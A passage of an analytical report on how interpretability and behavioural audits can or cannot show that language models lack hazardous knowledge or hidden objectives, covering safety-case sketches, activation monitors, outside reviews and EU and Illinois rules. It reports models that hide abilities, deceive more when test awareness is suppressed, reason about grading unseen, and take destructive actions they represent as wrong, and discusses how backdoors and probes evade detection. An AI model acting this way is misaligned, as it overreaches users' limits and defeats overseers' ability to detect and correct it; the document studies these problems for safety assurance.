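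These models were weak for their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A developer of a much larger model would also have to report how much its filter misses. If 10,000 web pages contain a hazardous detail and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain, and a large model might learn the detail from those. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

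### Which clean result counts against which threat

An internal search tests whether a particular tool can read the knowledge in the model as it currently runs, while a recovery attempt tests whether a certain amount of effort can make the model use it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe detected answers that did not appear in 1,000 samples. On RMU models, however, probes missed knowledge that was later recovered, because RMU had deliberately altered the activations that probes read.

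A clean probe result is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent from a filtered model than from an unlearned one. Suppose the auditors are 90% sure that an unlearned model still stores the knowledge, and that a probe would detect it only 10% of the time because unlearning scrambled the activations. A clean result lowers the probability from 90% to 89%. A clean result from a retraining test that detects the knowledge 95% of the time would instead lower it from 90% to 31%. For a filtered model, suppose the initial probability is 10% and the probe's detection rate is 80%, since nobody has trained the model to defeat it. A clean result lowers the probability to about 2%.

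The detection rates in this example are invented, but auditors could measure the rate for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, which have the same architecture. A tool that finds the hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model and not in the filtered one has passed both a positive and a negative control. O'Brien and colleagues note that there has been little research on how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a model.

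| Threat | Most informative clean result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks the model directly | Repeated questioning, with reasoning switched on | Stored answers that rarely appear |
| A user of a chat service tries many unusual prompts | Failed recovery through prompts, or a failed retraining test | Prompts and methods nobody tried |
| Someone downloads the weights and retrains the model | Failed retraining | Longer training or better data |
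| The model holds back what it knows during tests | A probe given candidate answers, together with failed retraining | Answers the auditors did not list |
| A user supplies the missing information | Poor performance with the information in the prompt | Harder tasks and better documents |

If retraining recovers the knowledge, the safety case doesn't automatically fail for a model offered only through a chat service, because users can't retrain it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only that the knowledge is hard enough to reach. They still prefer to test for removal because nobody can try every prompt, and earlier claims of resistance to hostile prompts proved too optimistic. For a model with downloadable weights, a developer can't rely on the knowledge being merely hard to reach, and a clean probe result is a poor substitute for a retraining test.

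O'Brien and colleagues cite several arguments that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model fundamentally lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. The recovery test's main advantage in an inability argument is that it can provide this evidence. But the researchers say their own attacks set only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A safety case should therefore state how much retraining the model withstood and on what data.

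### Hazards made of harmless facts

All these tests check facts one at a time, but some hazards come from combining several facts. Suppose a model stores the correct doses for two cold remedies that contain the same painkiller. An auditor who checks each dose separately will find nothing wrong. But if a parent asks whether a child can take both remedies, the model may give dangerous advice if it doesn't add up the painkiller in the two doses.

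People who want to cause harm can also combine harmless facts. A person's running route, usual starting time and training partner's holiday dates are each harmless, but together they reveal when that person will be alone. The model can work out this conclusion while answering, so no single component has to store it. An auditor who has cleared 1,000 facts individually still hasn't checked the 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three that they form. Most of these combinations are meaningless, but the auditor needs a threat model to know which ones matter.

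Calderon and colleagues identify a category of facts that a model cannot complete from the original passage but can answer questions about after reasoning. They suggest that the model may infer these facts from others it stores, although their test may also have missed some stored facts. Few of the Wikipedia facts they tested fell into this category, but they had chosen those facts partly because the answers were hard to guess. The category could be larger in technical subjects, where many results follow from general principles. An auditor who searched for such a result as a stored claim would correctly find nothing, even if the model could derive it.

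The unlearning tests do not cover this possibility. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from their version of WMDP because their method needs facts where knowing one does not help a model guess another. They say the method cannot test whether a model has unlearned a capability such as programming. O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP's biology questions measure factual knowledge, while biological risk may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. Developers' own thresholds for chemical and biological risk refer to how much a model helps people, which a test of factual knowledge cannot measure.

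A task's need for several pieces of knowledge can also help the developer. If a harmful task needs ten pieces and one is hard to find or work out, removing that one may block the task. Filtering by subject has an advantage over deleting listed facts because it removes whole documents, including many related details that a model could have used to work out what is missing. But it leaves in the general science that the model needs for legitimate work, and a user may be able to supply the missing piece. To find out whether the removal blocks the task, testers have to give the model the whole task, with the documents and tools that a user would have, and measure how far it gets.

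## How developers have used internal evidence before release

Developers already cite evidence from inside their models at release, though they have mostly looked for bad intentions and awareness of being tested. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for models more dangerous than any it sold at the time. One relies on interpretability and describes what such an argument would have to establish.

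### The 2024 sketch, premise by premise

Anthropic grades its models by AI Safety Level (ASL). The sketches concern a hypothetical model at ASL-4, whose developer can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deceive its testers. The developer has to show that the model will not sabotage the organisation using it, hide its abilities or motives until after release, or undermine the systems that check it.

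The interpretability sketch is an argument that the model could not do any of this without activating features the developer monitors or being caught in a steering experiment. It needs about nine premises.

| Premise | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| The developer has trained feature dictionaries on every layer | Coverage |
| Staff have listed concepts relevant to sabotage and matched features to them, using a weaker model's labels and experiments with prompts and steering | Coverage |
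| The dictionaries were trained on enough pretraining data to include any feature a hidden backdoor would use | Coverage |
| Nobody used the features in training, so the model had no incentive to keep them inactive | Protects the detector |
| The developer monitors the features whenever the model is in use, and ends the session if a high-concern feature activates | Turns detection into prevention |
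| Steering the model to treat a test as real, unmonitored use neither raises its scores nor makes it misbehave | Evidence against hidden behaviour |
| In three models with planted misbehaviour, the features activated at every offence and stayed inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off prevented the offences | Validation |
| Experiments confirm that the features used for steering change what the model treats as true | Validation |
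| A "red team" that knew the procedure tried to build a misbehaving model that would escape it, and failed every time | Validation |

All this evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic says that none of the three sketches fully succeeds. The listed concepts include deception, secret agendas and malign plans. If a model gave a parent the tenfold painkiller dose while trying to help, there would be no reason to expect any of these concepts to be active.

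The premise about backdoors is an attempt to solve the problem of the missing London boroughs. Developers would measure how many pretraining examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many repetitions a dictionary needs to learn a feature. The dictionary must then see at least this share of the pretraining data:

*share = repetitions needed per feature / examples needed per backdoor*

If a backdoor takes 1,000 examples to implant and a feature takes 100 repetitions to learn, the required share of the training data is 10%. A random 10% would contain fewer than 100 of the backdoor examples about half the time, so a careful developer might use 15%. But if a backdoor takes only 250 examples and a feature takes 1,000 repetitions, even the whole training set contains too few examples. Anthropic concedes that the measurements might come out this way.

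The calculation also assumes that deliberate backdoors need fewer examples than natural misalignment, so a dictionary good enough for detecting backdoors is also good enough for detecting natural misalignment. The sketch does not extend this assumption to single facts, such as a dose, which a model might learn from fewer repetitions than a backdoor requires.

The validation premises are weaker than they look. The sketch claims that the features will reveal dangerous reasoning "with high probability", but three detections in three test models are compatible with a sensitivity of 37%. Anthropic also worries that real misalignment may work differently from the kind planted in test models. It is also unclear when the red-team exercise should end. If the defenders lose one round, improve their method and win every later round, they may only have learned to catch the kinds of model that this red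 team builds.

False alarms alone could make the plan unworkable. In Anthropic's example, a feature for intending harm might activate when the model writes about Voldemort. Under the sketch, the developer withdraws the model if high-concern features activate more than a handful of times. A service with a million conversations a day has 100 million in about three months, so limiting false alarms to five would require a false-alarm rate of one in 20 million conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 60 million harmless conversations without an alarm to demonstrate that rate. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower sensitivity.

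In another of the sketches, on controlling a model that may be hostile, the developer trains a probe to distinguish staged tests from real use by reading the model's activations. If the probe performs badly enough, the developer concludes that the model cannot distinguish them either. Anthropic thinks this test may be too strict, because a probe can succeed by using accidental differences between the two sets of examples that the model would never use. Failure by the probe is therefore fairly good evidence that the model cannot distinguish them, at least for the examples tested and for patterns that a linear probe can read.

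### Claude Opus 4.6

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says it used three interpretability tools "to assess and understand specific model behaviors": activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an answer. This is a narrower task than in the sketch, where the developer searches for every dangerous pattern of reasoning.

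Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) contributed to the same audit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was not English. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

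In this case an internal tool revealed something like a false belief in the model, though only about the user in a particular conversation. The researchers started from visibly strange behaviour and could confirm the explanation by looking at the data. The tool's sensitivity hardly mattered, because a confirmed finding remains valid however many others the tool missed.

The NLAs also indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that they cannot check these readings directly, because nobody can observe what the model believed. Instead, they showed that signs of test awareness appeared more often in evaluation transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic, as expected if the readings are accurate. This is good evidence that NLAs detect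 some test awareness, but it does not show what share they miss.

| What a clean result needs | The 2024 sketch | NLA evidence on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| List of targets | Concepts related to sabotage | Behaviours already noticed, and awareness of being tested |
| Coverage | Every layer, and enough data to learn a backdoor's features | One layer, on selected transcripts |
| Detection rate on planted positives | Three out of three test models (hypothetical) | Measured on another model with one planted objective; no known positives for test awareness |
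| False-alarm rate | No activation in harmless situations (hypothetical) | No known negatives for test awareness; some descriptions contain false details |

Anthropic's formal decision about Opus 4.6's safety level depended on the model's capabilities. To conclude that the model could not automate AI research, the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

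The card does contain one argument based on a search that found nothing. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, which would have given a misaligned model a chance to interfere. The company did not consider this a significant risk because it thinks its training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and it reports that "we found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6".

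Those two reasons correspond to the prior probability and the clean result in Bayes' rule, although Anthropic doesn't give a number for either in that passage. If the prior were 2% and the whole assessment had a 50% chance of detecting such goals, the clean result would lower the probability to about 1%. Most of the reassurance would then come from the low prior, which rests on whatever justifies Anthropic's confidence in its training.

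### Later Claude models

The alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview also included analyses of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of its system card. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that during this audit, the NLA showed that in some training transcripts the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded, although it wrote nothing about this.

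In the card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic uses internal evidence to support a conclusion directly. The company had observed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and it adds that "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This counts against the charitable explanation that the model did not register the actions as violations. The inference is still open to the problem that Chalmers raised about *kill* and *humans*. If the evidence is an active feature for wrongdoing, the model may represent the action as wrong, or the question of wrongdoing may only have come up.

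Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 with an experiment much like the steering test in the 2024 sketch. According to allthings.how, the model mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the standard behavioural audit. But when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. The hoped-for result in the sketch was no difference. Anthropic said the result needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it.

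This result could mean that the model behaves better when it represents a situation as a test, in which case ordinary tests understate how often it deceives. Or the suppression may have disturbed the model in some other way. Anthropic warned in the sketch that steering can produce highly unusual activations. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount and checking whether deception rises as much.

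Anthropic's overall judgement of alignment risk has since become less favourable. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5, whose risk the company had judged to be very low. Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to any internal search.

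This kind of comparison carries over any error in the earlier assessment. If the auditors missed a fault in Fable 5 and Opus 5 has the same one, the fault will not count as a new concern.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, repeats the judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low and refers to an August risk report for the reasons. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes an automated behavioural audit as the most comprehensive alignment test Anthropic runs. The audit puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, some modelled on real incidents, and Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits. The most prominent evidence for this release is therefore behavioural, and the audit score is not the result of examining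 the model's internals.

### OpenAI's monitors and safety cases

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions, its available written reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

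The company applies this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 it extended the monitoring to every use of its Astra model with tools, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation required for the activity it covers.

This is close to the monitoring premise in Anthropic's sketch, but it makes an important improvement by having investigators check each alarm before anyone stops the model. OpenAI can therefore tolerate many more false alarms and make the classifiers more sensitive. A false alarm over a story about Voldemort would use some computing time instead of counting towards the model's withdrawal. But the classifiers only detect dangerous activity as it happens, so OpenAI would learn little from a month without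 alarms about what else the model's weights store.

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The reported measures include cleaning training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, hardening the isolated environments where models run, and keeping records that nobody can alter. The guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. None of these measures requires examining a model's components, although an internal tool could help detect whether a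 model recognises tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it has less evidence that the model is aligned. It also assesses "monitorability", which it defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

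That definition makes the model's written reasoning a central source of evidence. This evidence works for a plan that the model writes out, but it would not work for the painkiller dose, because a model that recalls a wrong fact may state it without reasoning, or may write reasoning that treats the dose as correct.

### Intentions inside, facts outside

None of the internal checks described above searched for stored factual claims. Anthropic used its tools to look for explanations of odd behaviour, awareness of tests, thoughts about grading and signs that a model represented its own actions as wrong. OpenAI uses its classifiers to look for dangerous activity. Anthropic tests factual accuracy by examining the model's answers, as in the honesty section of the Opus 4.6 card, which assesses whether the model gives accurate results without inventing things.

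It is reasonable to use internal tools to look for deception and questioning to look for wrong doses, because internal tools add the most where questioning is least reliable. Anyone can usually find a wrong dose by comparing the model's answer with the drug label. No such outside record exists for a model's intentions, and good behaviour during a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. However, a developer cannot use a clean search for deception to claim that the model stores no dangerous doses. That result barely changes the probability of a wrong dose, because a model that has learned a dose incorrectly can repeat it without any deception.

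### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

The most direct outside criticism came from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, and had access to an unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. METR concluded that other similar behaviours might remain undetected.

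Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many kinds of misbehaviour an assessment missed. Suppose an assessment finds 20 kinds and later use of the model reveals 10, six of which were already on the list. The assessment caught six of the 10 found independently, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all kinds and that there are about 33 in total. The two searches found 24 between them, so about nine remain unknown. The estimate is too low if some behaviours are hard to find in both settings. Developers could publish this figure for their own assessments whenever users report new faults, with almost no extra work.

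METR also said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody deciding whether to release a model has this kind of evidence. Its predictive value is also limited, since by Littlewood and Strigini's formula a month without failure gives, by itself, only even odds of another. METR had other knowledge to draw on, but still found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Among other things, it recommended deeper investigation of test awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises, and internal tools could help with both.

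Other reviews had a narrower purpose. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, the interface programmers use to send text to a model. It used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing agreed with its findings on AI research, but this agreement does not support its separate judgement about misalignment.

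OpenAI gave METR (2026) API access to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and to the model's unedited written reasoning, along with answers to a questionnaire about risk. A reviewer with this access can question a model at length but cannot train a probe on its activations or search its weights, and so has to rely on the developer's account of any internal evidence. METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and Anthropic could edit the Opus 5.5 summary before METR signed it off.

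Anthropic credits the UK AI Safety Institute with several rounds of feedback on the earlier 2024 sketches, including advice on what makes a good safety case and on limitations the sketches needed to address. Anthropic does not present this feedback as an endorsement of the interpretability evidence.

### The case for internal evidence as one layer

Developers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that their safety cases don't rely on an internal search alone. OpenAI describes its protections as layers that limit harm if one of them fails. Anthropic's sketches were also meant to be combined, and in their interpretability argument, feature monitoring serves as an independent check on alignment training. A method with poor sensitivity can still be useful if it catches problems other methods miss.

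Test awareness is the best example of how internal evidence can improve a behavioural test. Suppose, with invented rates, that a test catches 80% of misbehaving models that don't recognise it as a test and none of those that do, and that half recognise it. Its overall sensitivity is 40%, so a clean result lowers a 10% prior probability of misbehaviour to 6.3%. If an internal tool detects 60% of the cases of recognition, and testers rewrite the scenario in those cases until the model no longer recognises it, sensitivity rises to 64% and a clean result lowers the prior to 3.8%. The tool doesn't detect misbehaviour itself, but it shows testers where the behavioural test would have failed so that they can fix it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that realistic rewriting reduces measured awareness, so this use is plausible.

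Internal evidence can also correct a mistaken explanation, as it did when Opus 4.6 switched languages. A developer who had seen only the Russian answers might have trained the model to reply in English and left the faulty data in place. Karvonen and colleagues' null results with CHIVE are a reason not to expect such corrections often, although a developer can follow up an internal clue with further experiments, which the predictor in those tests could not do.

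The defence depends on the layers failing for different reasons. This is plausible for a behavioural test and an awareness detector, but much less so for several tools that read the same activations. The internal layer also has to stay separate from training, as the 2024 sketch required. Anthropic added, however, that a weaker rule might be enough if training on the monitored features proved useful.

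An internal check protects users only if some result would change what the developer does. Suppressing Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested produced an unwelcome result, and the release went ahead. The other evidence may have justified this, but without a limit fixed in advance, outsiders cannot tell how bad the result would have had to be to stop the release. OpenAI's proposed blocking thresholds for test recognition would set such a limit for one internal property, provided the company publishes the thresholds and the error rates of the tool that measures test recognition.

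## What regulators could accept under European and American law

Developers have mostly decided for themselves what internal evidence to publish. Lawmakers in the European Union and Illinois have begun to specify what developers of the most capable models must show, and to whom. Neither set of rules specifies how much weight an auditor should give to a search that found nothing.

### What a provider must show in the EU

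The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU market. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

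Providers can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a provider following the Code complies, which saves it administrative work. The relevant part is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under this chapter.

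Before releasing a model, a provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. In it, the provider must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margin used, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case because it combines an argument, evidence and a scope.

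Providers that follow the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health. A wrong painkiller dose would probably not count as a systemic risk, because much weaker models can also get a dose wrong. A search that found no wrong doses would therefore matter little in a Model Report, but one that found no hazardous biological knowledge would bear directly on the first of the four risks.

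### No stated standard of proof

The Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning that their results are accurate in the test setting, apply outside it, and can be reproduced. Providers can demonstrate accuracy with large enough samples, measurements of statistical power and repeated runs. Power is the right measure for a negative result because it is the probability that the test would have found an effect of a given size. But the Code sets no minimum for power, sample size or detection rate, and providers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

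The introductory recitals come closest to setting a standard of proof. Under them, providers should often use state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with less advanced ones. The recitals don't define "conclusively" with a number. A component-level audit with 60% sensitivity would hardly be conclusive on any reading, but a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about one with 95%.

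Providers also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. They define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then apply a safety margin, which must allow for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". An audit method's record of detecting planted positives is a measure of its historical accuracy, so the AI Office could ask for a wider margin from a provider whose method missed 40% of them.

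Under the Code, evaluation teams should receive, where appropriate, a model's activations, its gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access on the same terms. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. A provider could therefore submit a component-level audit but doesn't have to. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, adversarial testing and models with planted faults, but no interpretability tool.

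A provider can skip outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Under the second exemption, any error in the earlier assessment can carry over to the new model. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5 could carry over errors in the same way.

### Illinois, California and New York

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits, starting in 2028, of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.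 The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, chiefly to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to search the model's internals for weapons knowledge before each release, the auditor would check that the search took place. The auditor may also report whether the search could have found anything, but does not have to.

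An auditor may have trouble getting the evidence to answer this question. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the audit provisions do not mention weights or activations, and the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but interpretability has no such standards yet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, until a third study showed that both were partly right.

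The Illinois law doesn't cover the painkiller dose. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which would include a lethal dose printed in a pharmacology textbook.

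For hazardous knowledge, the ban on misleading statements may affect developers' wording more than the audit does. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable. Suppose a developer announces that its model "stores no weapons knowledge" after one probe finds none, even though it knows that the probe caught only 20% of planted examples. If the model turns out to have such knowledge, the developer will struggle to defend the statement as reasonable. Writing "we detected none" and giving the detection rate would be much safer.

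California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on their own assessment of catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days, but it doesn't require an outside audit before launch, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois was the first state to mandate independent audits, so developers in California and New York can decide for themselves how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois requirements, but only if it mandates audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

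### Whether good behaviour can prove an absence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments expect behavioural tests to support claims that such tests cannot verify. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. By Bayes' rule, a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective therefore stays at 10% however many clean tests the developer runs.

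Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from observation to claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also rated 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks by comparing the access that each one's evidence requires with the access outside evaluators normally get. In all 21, evaluators lacked the access needed for at least one claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain skill. A claim about a model's answers to a list of dosing questions would also qualify.

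Seth and Sankarapu overstate what the law demands. An EU provider has to justify that a risk is acceptable, which is less than proving that its model has no hidden objective. They concede that many governments may have chosen to regulate developers' procedures because nobody can achieve absolute verification. They also rate the EU Code as relying on behavioural access alone, although the Code provides for access to activations and gradients. They checked only four of their 21 ratings against primary legal texts, and the Code's rating was not one of them.

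Concealment is also often imperfect. Ordinary chat exposed the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of AuditBench runs. At that detection rate, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of hidden behaviour to 6.7%. The argument applies in full only to a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but regulators would most want to detect such a model.

### The same problem one level down

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add internal evidence. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If an audit caught 95% of hidden objectives with the same false alarm rate, a clean result would reduce a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective to about 0.6%. But those probes read activations while the model was being deceptive, and could miss an objective that stayed inactive on every test prompt. A search of the weights could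 also miss it if it were hidden like the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

Internal audits therefore reduce the gap but don't close it. A model could pass both kinds of test only if neither its answers nor its activations revealed its objective. This is probably harder than keeping the objective out of its answers alone, unless training has altered the activations that the probe reads, as some unlearning methods do. Seth and Sankarapu also cite Anthropic's hidden-objectives exercise in support of interpretability tools, but the successful teams also had the training data, so their success doesn't show that the tools were responsible.

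Seth and Sankarapu recognise that probes could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. Their answer is to require three kinds of evidence that agree:

1. A probe predicts whether a prompt will trigger the claimed behaviour, such as refusing to help make a bioweapon.
2. An intervention shows that disabling certain components weakens the behaviour.
3. A comparison shows that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during safety training.

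In their proposed pilot, an outside verifier tries to reproduce each result in a secure computing environment, with minimum scores set beforehand, and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails. They think this is feasible today for probes and smaller interventions on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the full set of tests on the largest models.

The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples and doesn't determine how many it will miss. If the probe's scores for positive and negative examples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a sensitivity of only 50% at a 1% false alarm rate. A clean result would then lower a 10% prior to 5.3%. The probe and the intervention also both depend on activations, so a poor choice of prompts could make both give wrong results.

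The pilot tests claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context". Testers can observe reliable refusal, for example, and trace it to components of the model. The absence of a hidden objective gives them no such behaviour to trace, so a model could pass the pilot and still have a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible enough, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Governments already have reason to do so for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective.

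### Wording a clean result as a financial auditor would

Financial auditors regularly sign statements about accounts they have checked only in part. Suppose the auditors in a larger version of the painkiller audit list 10,000 dosing statements, draw 2,000 at random, search the model's activations for a wrong dose in each, and flag none. In earlier trials, the same procedure caught 48 of 60 wrong doses planted in copies of the model, a sensitivity of 80%, and flagged none of 60 correct doses planted in the same way.

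Auditors of accounts plan their work with this formula:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditors miss it. In the painkiller case, a model might learn wrong doses from bad web pages (inherent risk), and the developer's screening of medical text might not remove those pages (control risk). If these risks are 50% and 40%, and the auditors want an audit risk of at most 5%, they can accept a detection risk of up to 25%. Better screening lowers control risk, so a developer that has it could justify a less sensitive search.

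The product is the chance, before the audit, that the model has the fault and the auditors miss it. The chance that a model with a clean result has the fault is slightly higher (5.9% with the figures above), because the clean result rules out the cases in which the auditors would have found something.

Detection risk also depends on materiality, the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the report. The table shows the probability that the auditors miss every error, first at the 80% sensitivity measured on planted doses, then at 32%, which would apply if natural errors were 2.5 times harder to detect.

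| Wrong doses among the 10,000 | Detection risk at 80% sensitivity | Detection risk at 32% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 10 | 17% | 52% |
| 1 | 84% | 94% |

If 50 wrong doses is the material number, the audit meets the 25% limit at either sensitivity. If ten is, it does so only when natural errors are about as easy to detect as planted ones. It comes nowhere near the limit for a single wrong dose. (The calculation treats misses as independent, and for simplicity keeps the other two risks the same for every row.)

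Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the accounts give a fair view". Limited assurance requires less work and produces a negative statement, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the accounts are wrong". An accountant can also agree to carry out certain checks and report only the findings, without giving any assurance. The choice of level depends on professional judgement as well as arithmetic.

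In this audit, the auditors could defensibly give reasonable assurance that fewer than 50 listed doses are wrong, and limited assurance that fewer than ten are. For the claim that none is wrong, they should report only their checks and findings. Limited assurance on that claim would be especially misleading, because "nothing has come to our attention" sounds reassuring even when the auditors had an 84% chance of missing the error. Seth and Sankarapu note that accounting researchers have long studied this difference between what auditors can verify and what readers expect of them.

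### Rating the same result with GRADE

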